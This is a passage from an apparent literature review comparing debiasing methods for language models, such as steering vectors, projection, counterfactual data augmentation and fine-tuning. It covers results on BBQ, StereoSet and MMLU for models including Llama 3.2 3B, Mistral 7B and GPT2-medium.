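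The problem also did not appear everywhere. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of questions answered barely changed, and the score for clear questions fell in all six categories tested. Answering less often accounted for more than half of the change in 17% of the 99 combinations of models and settings.

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing run-time edits of a chat model with retraining. They used the same BBQ examples to fine-tune Mistral 7B and to compute steering vectors, which they added to its activations. Steering improved BBQ results by 12.8% on average and fine-tuning by 6.2%, though fine-tuning did better on StereoSet. Steering also changed MMLU scores less than fine-tuning did. At the strength that worked best on BBQ validation questions, it lowered the MMLU score by 3.8%.

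None of the four chat-model studies tested CDA; fine-tuning on BBQ answers is a different method. Adding a vector is also different from projection. Drechsel and Herbold left the Llama models out of their CDA results, and Korkmaz and colleagues tested CDA on Llama 2 7B but not projection. GPT2-medium is the largest model with results for both methods in these benchmark and chat-model studies.
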